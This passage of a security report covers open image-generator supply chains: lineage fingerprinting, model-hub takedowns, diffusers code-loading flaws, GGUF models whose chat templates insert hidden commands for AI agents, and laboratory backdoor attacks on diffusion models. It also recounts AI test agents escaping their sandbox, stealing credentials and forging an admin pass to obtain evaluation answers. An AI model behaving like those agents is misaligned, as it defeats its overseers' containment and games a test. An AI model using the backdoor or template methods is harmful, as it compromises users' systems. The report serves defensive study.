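A LoRA gives no protection in any of these cases, because it runs on top of the complete base model. A fault in a component that every derived model keeps, such as an unchanged text encoder, would affect all of them.

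### Recognising a family from its images

A team that buys generated images, or uses a generator through a website, may have no tags or weights to examine. Chen and colleagues' method, LineagePrint, needs only a set of images from the same generator. An existing detector of AI-generated images turns each image x into a list of numbers, φ(x). The method keeps the combinations of those numbers that best separate the generators it already knows, and averages them over the set. The result is the set's fingerprint:

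f(S) = (1/k)·Σ Wᵀφ(x) − m_P

Here k is the number of images in the set S, and W selects the useful combinations. The last term, m_P, is the average for a separate pool of generated images compressed and resized in the same way. Subtracting it removes changes the processing made to every image. LineagePrint then assigns the set to the known generator with the nearest fingerprint, or flags it as unknown if none is close enough.

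An image's fingerprint depends partly on what the image depicts, and averaging over several images reduces that effect. For example, a fingerprint might be a single number, with a true value of 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5 for Stable Diffusion XL. If single images typically land 3 away from their generator's true value, one image is weak evidence of its origin. The average of eight independent images would typically be off by only 3/√8, or about 1.1. A set that averaged 2.6 would be attributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5.

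Chen and colleagues tested whether LineagePrint could separate 29 unfamiliar generators from 12 known ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a set of images from an unfamiliar generator gets a more suspicious score than a set from a known one. Guessing would give 0.5. LineagePrint scored 0.89 with eight images and 0.63 with one, while the best competing method scored 0.82 with eight. At a setting meant to keep false alarms below 5%, LineagePrint flagged 66% of the sets from unfamiliar generators.

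For tracing families, the results depend heavily on how much someone changed the model. With sets of 16 images, Chen and colleagues got these results for relatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL:

| Relatives | Sets traced to the right base |
|---|---|
| Close relatives, such as light fine-tunes and merges | 551 of 576 (96%) |
| Fine-tunes with a strong style of their own, such as anime | 1 of 360 (0.3%) |

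Results were similarly uneven for FLUX.1 [dev], the model with the most recorded children. The method correctly traced a smaller version of it in 96% of sets, but a portrait fine-tune in only 4% and the variant FLUX.1 Krea [dev] in none. An easier test measures how close a set is to a particular base, even if another base is closer. On that test, the method reached an AUROC of 0.92 for 25 relatives with documented origins.

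Replacing the decoder can also cause the method to attribute images to the wrong model. When Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder from version 2.1, the method attributed all 24 sets to version 2.1, although the denoiser still came from version 1.5. The method also failed when Stable Diffusion XL generated images at an unusual size, 512 pixels, and no longer attributed any of those sets to that model. Adding fingerprints made at the smaller size fixed the same problem for other model families.

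The method also needs comparison images that were processed the same way as the images being tested. When the researchers used unprocessed images instead, false alarms rose to 35%. A platform that receives images after several rounds of uploading and compression may not know how to reproduce that processing.

A match helps a security team because it suggests which public warnings to look for. A failure to match is much weaker evidence. Animagine XL 3.1 began with Stable Diffusion XL's weights, yet the method traced none of its sets to that base, and the model could still have inherited a fault from it. The fingerprint also does not indicate whether a model has a backdoor.

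### Dependence on the host

An organisation can depend on a set of weights without depending on the website that supplied them, as the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, which had published the model, deleted it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) linked it to the production of child sexual abuse material. That would be another reason to remove the model, although Runway did not give it.

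Software that fetched Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Runway's address stopped working when the model was taken down. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 reported an error when trying to download it for a popular image-generation program, and another user recommended a copy of the model. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned other users that the model was gone and told them to use a different one.

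The weights remained easy to find. The best-known copy, which Hugging Face has listed with 2.36 million downloads, belongs to an account with one team member. Its operator states on the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* that the account is not affiliated with Runway. Other users have since copied both the weights and the model card from that account. On the page *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, another account describes its copy as an archival re-upload.

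Nothing suggests that anyone altered these copies. But users who had trusted Runway now had to trust a stranger, unless they had kept a hash of the original files to check the copies against. The removal moved a great many people to a new supplier at once, and most of them probably chose it by name.

Hugging Face decides which models stay on its site, which appear in search results and who may download them. In October 2026 it took down a language model that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

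That makes the ownership of Hugging Face important. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia, the chipmaker he runs, had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. He said more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services, and not require Nvidia hardware. DW reported a similar assurance from Hugging Face that it would remain an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia.

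The sale had not been completed as of the latest report, from 28 October. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, and whether Nvidia could use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to a regulatory filing cited by Fortune (2026).

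A new owner of Hugging Face could change the terms of access, the rules for removing models and the amount spent on security, but not the weights people have already downloaded. Security spending matters more since the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Huang said Nvidia would improve safety and reliability, among other things. If it does, the purchase could make tampering harder, but it would also put the main source of open models under a company with its own interests.

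### When sharing makes users safer

A popular shared model attracts outside researchers, and one discovery can warn everyone who uses it. If every organisation trained its own generator, each would have its own faults and few people would look for them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images from LAION, a public database in which outside researchers found links to child abuse images. LAION later released a cleaned version of the database. The existing model did not change, but its users could at least learn what had gone into it.

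Inspection of this kind is becoming harder. Among the models that Longpre and colleagues annotated, those with public training data received 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. Thousands of people might also examine a base model such as FLUX.1 [dev] without anyone looking closely at a particular fine-tune, so an attacker who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have good reason to tamper with the fine-tune.

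The other protection is a local copy. Anyone who had saved Stable Diffusion 1.5 before Runway deleted its repository in August 2024 could keep using it without relying on the host, the publisher or a stranger's re-upload. But saved copies also make a bad model hard to withdraw. If Runway had deleted the repository because of a backdoor, those copies would have kept working, and re-uploads could have kept spreading the backdoor. Hugging Face could warn users of every model tagged as derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it would miss users of models whose uploaders had never named it as the parent.

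## Attacks found on model hubs and in loading software

Many developers load diffusion pipelines with diffusers, a free library from Hugging Face. In July 2026, security researchers published details of several flaws in it. Anyone who loaded a malicious repository with an affected version could run the attacker's program without intending to. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) report about 7 million downloads of the library a month, though that count can include many installs a day by the same automated build system.

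Loading a pipeline normally requires only code already in diffusers. Some repositories add a Python file, which the library is supposed to run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. The flaws allowed an attacker to bypass this restriction.

### A trust check in the wrong place

Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then determined again from the files on disk what to load and run. If it loaded code that the check had missed, that code ran without the user's permission. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

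| Record | Severity score | What went wrong | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check and the loader used different rules to recognise custom code | 14 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | Files could change between the check and the load | 20 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-44513 (three variants) | 8.8 | Some ways of loading a model bypassed the check | 14 May 2026 |

CVE-2026-45804 was the hardest to exploit. Zaban and Shani measured the gap between the check and the final download at about 0.3 seconds, and users who already had all the files on disk were not exposed.

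The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and counts 7.0 to 8.9 as high. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) lists the ratings behind the 8.8 for CVE-2026-44513. An attacker can work over the internet, needs no account on the victim's machine and faces no special difficulty, but the victim has to do something, in this case load the model. The attack can completely compromise the secrecy, integrity and availability of what is on the machine. In the scoring formula, these ratings become

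Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which the system rounds up to 8.8. The 0.77 stands for an easy attack. Replacing it with 0.44, the value for a difficult attack, gives 7.5, the same score as CVE-2026-45804. The formula doesn't measure how many people would load a malicious model or whether anyone has published one.

Zaban and Shani reported two of the flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported the three variants grouped under CVE-2026-44513. Hugging Face fixed them all in version 0.38.0, which makes the check at the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani give the release date as 30 April, while *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives it as 1 May. Hugging Face's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026),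 describes the workarounds as "mitigations, not fixes" and upgrading as the only complete remedy.

There is no public sign that attackers used the flaws before the fix. HOL's *Diffusers* (2026), a page that tracks CVE-2026-44513, did not list the vulnerability as known to be exploited when HOL last checked its sources on 26 November. This is weak reassurance, because a malicious repository could also deliver a working pipeline, so the victim would notice nothing to report.

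Zaban and Shani found a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. A user who had approved a repository's code could receive a newer version with only a printed warning. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem. The flaw also matters for image generation because many pipelines load their text encoders through transformers.

An attacker who can run code on a moderation team's computer doesn't need a backdoored generator, because they could relabel the training images or replace the finished classifier.

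### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Two weeks before Zaban and Shani published their findings, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents of unknown origin. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. The models escaped from the test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, and went there to get them. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

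Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one underlying server, took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test, according to the company's follow-up account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

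Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It also said it had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. In the follow-up on 27 July, it said more firmly that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

The agents came closest to the software supply chain on 13 July. OpenAI reports that they changed a private Hugging Face source repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to add changes to the main code. The request was closed without a merge, release or production deployment.

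These findings come mainly from the two companies involved, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account. The agents wanted test answers, so they had little reason to alter a model. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that every destructive command to the company's cloud services was only a simulation. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor might have used the same access differently.

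OpenAI's report also points to an easier way to tamper with models. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Someone with such a credential could replace a model under its publisher's name without breaking into Hugging Face. Neither company reports that the agents replaced any models this way.

### Malicious models on the hub

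On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. The five had 2,428 downloads by the next day, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The "victims" in the title are these downloads, and Düzgün explains that Hugging Face doesn't count people. The number of infected computers is unknown.

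All five were language models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on a personal computer. A GGUF file usually contains a chat template as well as the weights. The template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, and it can add instructions that the user never sees.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models with a Windows spying program attached after the weights. Their templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. Three models from another account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, their templates inserted a false instruction to download and run a script.

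The timdedid models resemble backdoored ones, since they have a trigger and hidden behaviour. But the behaviour comes from a template that anyone can read, so finding it doesn't require searching through billions of weights, and removing the template removes it.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that loading the files was not enough to infect anyone, because a person or an agent also had to run a command. An image pipeline that used such a model only as a text encoder would never show the model's answers, so the Mir2k trick would not work there in the same form.

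Five out of 3.27 million is about one repository in 655,000. This is how many Düzgün's methods could find on one day, after Hugging Face had removed other malicious models:

- In March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported a supposed language model with no real weights, only a small file that gave an attacker remote access. It had 108 downloads in three days.
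- In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that copied the real model's description almost word for word and came with a program for stealing passwords and other data.
- On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories connected to an AI agent that was publishing fake models to steal credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found no real victims. The agent had, however, infected the machine it was running on.

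The imitation of OpenAI's model had about 244,000 downloads, a hundred times as many as Düzgün's five combined. The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that someone had inflated the number to make the repository look trustworthy. Popularity on the hub is a poor safety check because attackers may be able to fake it.

The five models in Düzgün's scan were all labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models whose safety training someone has removed. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with these or similar labels in July. A moderation team might have a legitimate reason to want such an image generator, since an ordinary one may not generate the violent or sexual images that the team's classifier has to recognise. The team would then be choosing from models that strangers had altered, often with little record of how.

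### What a scan for malicious code can see

Düzgün's scan looked for signs of attack without running any models. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), it covered 572,184 chat templates. To find programs attached to a model, a scanner can compare the length of the file with the length its contents should have. A GGUF file lists where each block of weights begins and ends, so

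expected length = start of the weights + end of the last block

where the program measures the end of the last block from the start of the weights. If the weights start at byte 2,000 and the last block ends 50,000 bytes later, the file should be 52,000 bytes long. A file of 52,600 bytes has 600 that the model never uses. They might be harmless padding, so someone still has to examine them.

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus software nor scanners for pickle, another risky file format, raised an alert about the attack's live files. One of the hidden programs was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Stable Diffusion's denoiser has 0.86 billion weights, so at the usual four bytes per weight it takes up 3.4 GB, which is too large for the scan. At two bytes per weight,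 it would take up 1.7 GB, which is small enough.

A scan may also come too late. When researchers found the fake Qwen2 model in March, it had been online for three days. Some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported no problem, and others had not yet examined it.

Even a scanner that found all malicious code would miss a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor adds no code and leaves the file at its expected size. Finding such a backdoor requires studying the model's behavior or looking for statistical traces in its weights.

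Düzgün's result is therefore compatible with there being no backdoored image generators on Hugging Face, or hundreds.

### Which files can carry code

Pickle is Python's standard way of saving almost any object to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other programs. Opening a stranger's pickle file is much like running their software. The fake Qwen2 model used this method.

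Safetensors files contain no such instructions. Düzgün adds that the software that opens them rejects a file unless the declared blocks of weights fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program after the weights, as Mir2k did with GGUF.

Someone could still hide a program inside the numbers. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites, stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights, where small changes hardly affect the results. Safetensors treats such a program as numbers, so other software would have to extract and run it.

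A bigger limitation is that safetensors protects only the files that use it. A diffusion pipeline is a folder of weights, settings and sometimes code. The diffusers flaws involved Python files, so they could affect a repository whose weights were all in safetensors. A language model with safetensors weights can also have a poisoned chat template, which is stored in a separate file.

Safetensors is still worth requiring because it blocks a method that attackers have used, but a file in this format can contain a backdoored model.

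### What pinned versions and hashes prove

A team can pin a repository, which means setting its software to load one exact version instead of the latest. Hugging Face gives each version its own identifier. If the identifier matches, the team knows it has the version it chose, and the publisher's later changes will not reach the team unnoticed.

The Mir2k attack shows how pinning can help. Cornelißen reports that the account uploaded its files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Users who had pinned the original version would still have had the hidden program on their computers, but not the dangerous template with the instruction designed to start it.

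Pinning would also have protected against CVE-2026-45804, because both download requests would have received the same version. It would not have helped with CVE-2026-44827 if the pinned version already contained the attacker's file. Pinning the library as well as the model can do harm, since a team that stayed on diffusers 0.37 would have missed the fix.

A hash is a more direct check on a file's contents. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The chance that two given different files have the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so a match is practically proof that two files are identical.

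Cornelißen compared file hashes to confirm that a model on Ollama, another site for sharing models, was a copy of one of the timdedid models. It had a different name, but its hash matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report. The copy had 173 downloads and was still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Comparing hashes identifies only exact copies, because changing even one byte of the file changes the hash.

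Legitimate changes, such as converting a model from pickle to safetensors or storing its weights at lower precision, also produce a file whose hash doesn't match the publisher's. The original hash therefore cannot show whether the person who converted the model also tampered with it.

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can replace both the model and the hash listed next to it. A hash is more useful if the publisher also posts it somewhere else, or if the user recorded it before the attack.

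### What a signature adds

A digital signature shows who approved a file, or at least whose key they used. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. RSA is one common method for doing this.

Suppose a model's hash is 4. The publisher's private key is 7, and the public key consists of 3 and 33. To sign the model, the publisher raises the hash to the power of 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

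4⁷ mod 33 = 16

The signature is 16. A user raises it to the power of 3 and takes the remainder again:

16³ mod 33 = 4

This matches the model's hash, so the signature is valid. If someone changed the model so that its hash became 5, the check would fail. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

A pipeline contains many files, so the publisher can list all their hashes and sign the list. Users could then detect a replaced autoencoder or an added Python file. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models this way. Nvidia has used it since 2025 for models in its catalogue.

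Signatures would protect against the stolen Hugging Face credentials described above, because a thief could upload a new model but could not sign it if the publisher kept the private key elsewhere. Signatures would have helped less against the fake OpenAI repository, since an unsigned model is suspicious only to users who expect a signature. Mir2k could have signed its own malicious files, and the signature would have shown only that the files came from Mir2k.

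Attackers can also steal signing keys. OpenAI reports that its agents obtained the key that a software storage system used to sign access passes, then forged an administrator's pass, which the system accepted. That key was not used to sign models, but a stolen model-signing key would similarly let an attacker pass off a forged model as genuine.

Like a hash, a signature cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when an honest publisher signed it.

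### Inventories and isolation

A component inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists the models, datasets and software used to build a system. It is most useful after someone announces a problem. A team with a good inventory could have searched for every machine with a version of diffusers older than 0.38.0, or every classifier trained on images from a particular generator.

An inventory can show that a pipeline uses FLUX.2's autoencoder, but not whether the autoencoder is safe. An inventory that relies on uploaders' tags will also be incomplete.

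Unlike the other controls, isolation does not require the team to know whether a model is safe. The team runs the model on a separate machine or in a restricted environment, with no stored passwords and little or no internet access. If the repository contains malicious code, the damage should be limited to that machine or environment.

The July intrusion began when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to have no direct internet access, got around that restriction. They found a flaw in an internal service they could use to install software packages, and used it to reach the internet. Hugging Face's machines for processing datasets had a related weakness, since they held credentials that gave access to other systems.

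Isolation gives even less protection against a backdoored generator, because the team has to take the generated images out of the restricted environment to train its classifier. If the images contain a hidden pattern, this permitted transfer will carry it out too.

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which combines several of these controls. They advise organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of models with signatures and checksums, inspect imported pre-trained models in a secure area before using them, scan for malicious code, and test models after any modification. Of these measures, only testing could reveal a backdoor in the weights, and only if the tests trigger the backdoor or detect it some other way.

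### No confirmed case of a backdoored image generator

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone using a backdoored diffusion model against a real organisation. None of the incidents above involved one. The malicious models on Hugging Face were used to attack users' computers, usually to steal passwords or other credentials, and the OpenAI agents were looking for test answers.

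This may be because other attacks pay better. Someone who steals a password or a cryptocurrency wallet can profit within hours. To weaken a moderation system through its training images, an attacker would have to persuade the right team to use a backdoored generator, wait for the team to train a classifier, and hope the backdoor survived. The attempt could fail at any stage without the attacker finding out.

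Backdoors in image generators may also have gone unnoticed. Düzgün could count malicious programs because they leave recognisable traces in a file. A good backdoor leaves the generator working normally, and an image that a classifier wrongly allows looks like any other mistake. Nobody has done a large survey of image generators for this kind of tampering, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

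## Experiments that plant backdoors in image generators

Researchers have planted backdoors in image generators many times in the laboratory. The idea dates from 2022, when Chou and colleagues described BadDiffusion. In this attack, a trigger pattern in the random noise from which the model starts makes it draw one specific image that the attacker chose. Later attacks put the trigger in places an outsider can reach more easily, such as the prompt.

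### How BadDiffusion teaches a model two destinations

In the notation used earlier, ordinary training draws the noisy version x_t of an image x_0 from the distribution

q(x_t | x_0) = N(√ᾱ_t·x_0, (1−ᾱ_t)·I)

N stands for a normal distribution, with the mean before the comma and the variance after it. The I means that the noise in each pixel is independent. By the last step the mean is close to 0, so the model learns to start from noise centred on 0 and work back to a realistic image.

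BadDiffusion keeps this process for most of the training images and uses a different one for the rest:

q(x′_t | y) = N(√ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r, (1−ᾱ_t)·I)

Here y is the attacker's target image, and r is a training image with the trigger stamped over part of it. The variance is the same as before, but the mean now moves from the target towards the stamped image instead of towards 0.

Take a pixel under the trigger at about step 207, where √ᾱ_t is 0.8 and the noise has a weight of 0.6. Suppose the target has a value of −0.5 at this pixel, the trigger has 0.5, and the random draw is −0.5. Then

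x′_t = 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.6

By step 1,000, √ᾱ_t is only 0.006, and the mean has risen to 0.494, almost the trigger's full value. In the ordinary process, the mean would be nearly 0.

A network could not tell from one pixel which process produced it, because the shift is only 0.5 and noise typically varies by about 1 in either direction. But the triggers in the main experiments measured up to 14 by 14 pixels. In a black-and-white image, which has one number per pixel, the average noise across 196 pixels typically varies by only 1/√196, or about 0.07. The shift is seven times that, so a network can easily learn to tell the two cases apart.

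The attack also changes the training target. Normally the network learns to estimate only the noise. For a poisoned example, the target is the noise plus a small share of r, so that each generation step removes a little of the trigger along with the noise. The program that generates the images stays the same.

A backdoored model can generate ordinary images well because most users start from noise centred on 0, far from the trigger. For that noise, the model still learns its usual outputs from the normal training images, and the backdoor adds only one image to memorise.

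### What the first experiments measured

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two models that Google had released. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and generates images of objects at 32×32 pixels. The other was trained on the CelebA-HQ dataset and generates faces at 256×256 pixels.

They measured the mean squared error (MSE) between the target image and the images generated with the trigger, where 0 means a perfect copy, and did not report an attack success rate. For ordinary images they used FID, where lower is better. The table gives their results for a grey square that triggers a picture of a hat, and for a pair of glasses that triggers a picture of a cat. The poisoning rate is the share of training images given the altered process.

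| Poisoning rate | Objects: FID | Objects: MSE from hat | Faces: FID | Faces: MSE from cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 8.43 | 0.385 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | not tested | not tested |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.0070 | not tested | not tested |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 7.43 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 7.51 | 0.00002 |

An average error can come from a mixture of perfect copies and complete failures. Suppose each triggered image is either an exact copy of the hat or no closer to it than a clean model's images. At 5% poisoning, dividing the average error of 0.158 by the clean model's 0.241 would give a failure rate of 66%, and so an attack success rate of about 34%. At 10% poisoning, the success rate would be 97%. Scores on a separate measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, are close to these estimates, at 0.31 and 0.97.

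The same calculation for all ten pairs of triggers and targets on the object pictures gives success rates of 32–70% at 5% poisoning and 94–99% at 10%. The paper's conclusion that 5% is sufficient in most settings therefore seems optimistic for a fine-tuned model. Training from scratch with 5% poisoning produced almost perfect copies of the hat, but the ordinary images were worse, with an FID of 18.01.

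According to the table, the backdoored models produced better ordinary images than the clean one, possibly because of the extra training. Giving a clean model the same extra training would test this, and a note in the paper gives such a model's FID as 28.59. The note describes this as better than the original's 14.83, but a higher FID is worse, so either the number or the description must be wrong. The results show that a backdoor need not damage ordinary images, but they are weak evidence that it improves them.

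Image quality can also worsen sharply as the poisoning rate rises. With the grey square as trigger and a shape in the corner as target, FID rose from 12.86 at 20% poisoning to 55.42 at 90%. With a small stop sign as the trigger, FID stayed below 9 at both rates. An attacker would have little reason to go beyond 20% with either trigger.

### A general version, and where it struggles

BadDiffusion depended heavily on the sampler. In one test at 10% poisoning, the error was 0.009 with the original sampler but 0.128 with DDIM, a faster alternative. A clean model scored 0.148, so changing the sampler almost disabled the backdoor.

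The same three researchers returned to the problem a year later. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, write the altered noising process in a more general form:

x′_t = α̂(t)·y + ρ̂(t)·r + β̂(t)·ε

The three coefficients set how much of the target remains at step t, how much of the stamped image has replaced it, and how much noise there is. BadDiffusion is the special case in which they equal √ᾱ_t, 1−√ᾱ_t and √(1−ᾱ_t). The general form also covers many of the schedules that other types of diffusion model use.

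It also explains the trouble with DDIM. The original sampler adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM and many other fast samplers normally add none. In the equations for samplers without fresh noise, the network's estimate counts for only half as much. The share of the trigger that each step removes is then half of what it should be. VillanDiffusion corrects this by multiplying that share by

2 ÷ (1 + ζ)

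where ζ is 1 for samplers that add fresh noise and 0 for those that don't. The factor is therefore 1 or 2. With the correction, a model with 20% poisoning copied the hat with an error below 0.0002 under all ten fast sampler settings in the test. The attacker still has to decide during training which kind of sampler to prepare for, without knowing which one the user will choose.

TrojDiff, another attack from the same period, also worked with DDIM. But according to Chou and colleagues, it works only if the attacker can modify the sampler, so altering the weights on a model hub would not be enough.

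The general method worked much less well on latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. For the pair of glasses and the cat, the attack failed at poisoning rates of 30, 50 and 70% and succeeded only at 90%. For a stop sign and a hat, it failed at 30 and 50% and succeeded from 70%. On score-based models, a related family, the error for the hat never fell below 0.10, so many of the triggered images must have missed the target. The paper describes both extensions as successful, but the attack on latent diffusion succeeded only at very high poisoning rates.

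### Moving the trigger into the prompt

Triggers are easier to place in text-to-image models, where they can go in the caption. In another part of VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues froze the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained a LoRA on two sets of captioned pictures. They trained the model to draw a fixed target image whenever a caption ended with a chosen word or phrase.

Each caption serves twice in this training, once as written and once with the trigger added. The quantity to minimise is

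L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t, c′)‖²

The first term is the ordinary error for a real picture and its caption c. In the second, c′ is the caption with the trigger added and y_t is the target with noise mixed in. Both terms use the ordinary noising process, with no shift in the mean, and the starting noise needs no special pattern. The backdoor is only a link between some words and a picture, stored in the LoRA. A user could acquire it by adding the LoRA, a small style file, to a clean base model.

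The experiments counted a success when the generated image was close enough to the target. These are some of the results for a target showing a cartoon hacker:

| Trigger | Faces, with trigger | Faces, without | Pokémon, with trigger | Pokémon, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "latte coffee" | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 4.4% |
| "mignneko" | 100% | 1.0% | 100% | 15.7% |
| "cat" | 100% | 0.9% | 90.4% | 64.7% |
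| "anonymous" | 80.9% | 2.0% | 88.4% | 77.9% |
| four dots | 21.0% | 11.4% | 80.3% | 74.7% |

The results without the trigger matter as much as those with it. On Pokémon pictures, the trigger "anonymous" has a success rate of 88.4%, but the hacker also appears in 77.9% of images generated without it, which a user would notice at once.

Chou and colleagues attribute such failures to the frozen text encoder. If it turns a caption into almost the same numbers with and without the trigger, the denoiser has little to distinguish the two. They found that the model confused the two more often when this similarity was high. But similarity cannot be the whole explanation. On faces, "anonymous" worked 80.9% of the time when the target was the hacker but only 4.1% when it was a cat, although the captions, and therefore their similarity, were the same.

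The effect on ordinary images also depended on the training data. With the hacker as target, all but one of the backdoored face models had a better FID than the clean model. Every backdoored Pokémon model had a worse one. The Pokémon set has only 833 pictures, which may be too few to teach a model a backdoor without making its ordinary images worse.

Attackers can also put a prompt trigger in other parts of the pipeline. *Red teaming Retrieval Augmented Diffusion* (2026) summarises several earlier examples. Rickrolling the Artist retrains the text encoder, and BadT2I fine-tunes the denoiser on poisoned pairs of captions and images. EvilEdit changes selected weights in the denoiser so that the trigger acts much like a description of the target. Another attack misuses personalisation, a technique for teaching a model about a particular object from a few pictures.

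A backdoor's location affects how a user can remove it. Installing a clean text encoder would remove a backdoor planted by Rickrolling the Artist, but not one in the denoiser or a LoRA.

### Poisoning a ControlNet

A ControlNet gives an attacker another input to use, the control image (such as an outline) that sets the picture's layout. *Control ControlNet* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a backdoor for this kind of add-on. A more detailed study, *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), later measured how few poisoned images such a backdoor needs.

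The researchers froze the base model and trained only the ControlNet, on 1,000 images. For the poisoned examples, they placed a faint pattern on the source image, computed a new control image from it and paired that control image with the same explicit picture each time. The pattern survived the conversion to outlines, so the ControlNet learned to produce the explicit picture whenever the pattern appeared, whatever the prompt.

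The researchers tested poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10% (10, 50 and 100 images). They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2 on faces and on everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The attack succeeded in 64–100% of triggered cases, depending on the combination of poisoning rate, model and dataset. This range is wider than the 90–98% in the paper's summary, which covers only the lowest poisoning rate.

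Ten images are few enough for a malicious contributor to slip into someone else's dataset. An attacker who trains the ControlNet themselves doesn't need to keep the number so low and could use 100.

When the control image had no trigger, the backdoored ControlNet generated pictures close to those from a clean one on several standard measures of similarity and quality. A user who compared the two would have had little reason for suspicion.

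Further tests revealed some limits:

- The trigger was almost invisible when faint, but it became noticeable at about the strength where the attack became reliable.
- Users can choose how strongly the control image influences the result. The attack usually became dependable once this setting passed the halfway point.
- Faces on Stable Diffusion 2 resisted best. Even at full control strength, the average score for explicit content reached only about 0.65 out of 1.
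- The number of denoising steps made little difference in most cases.

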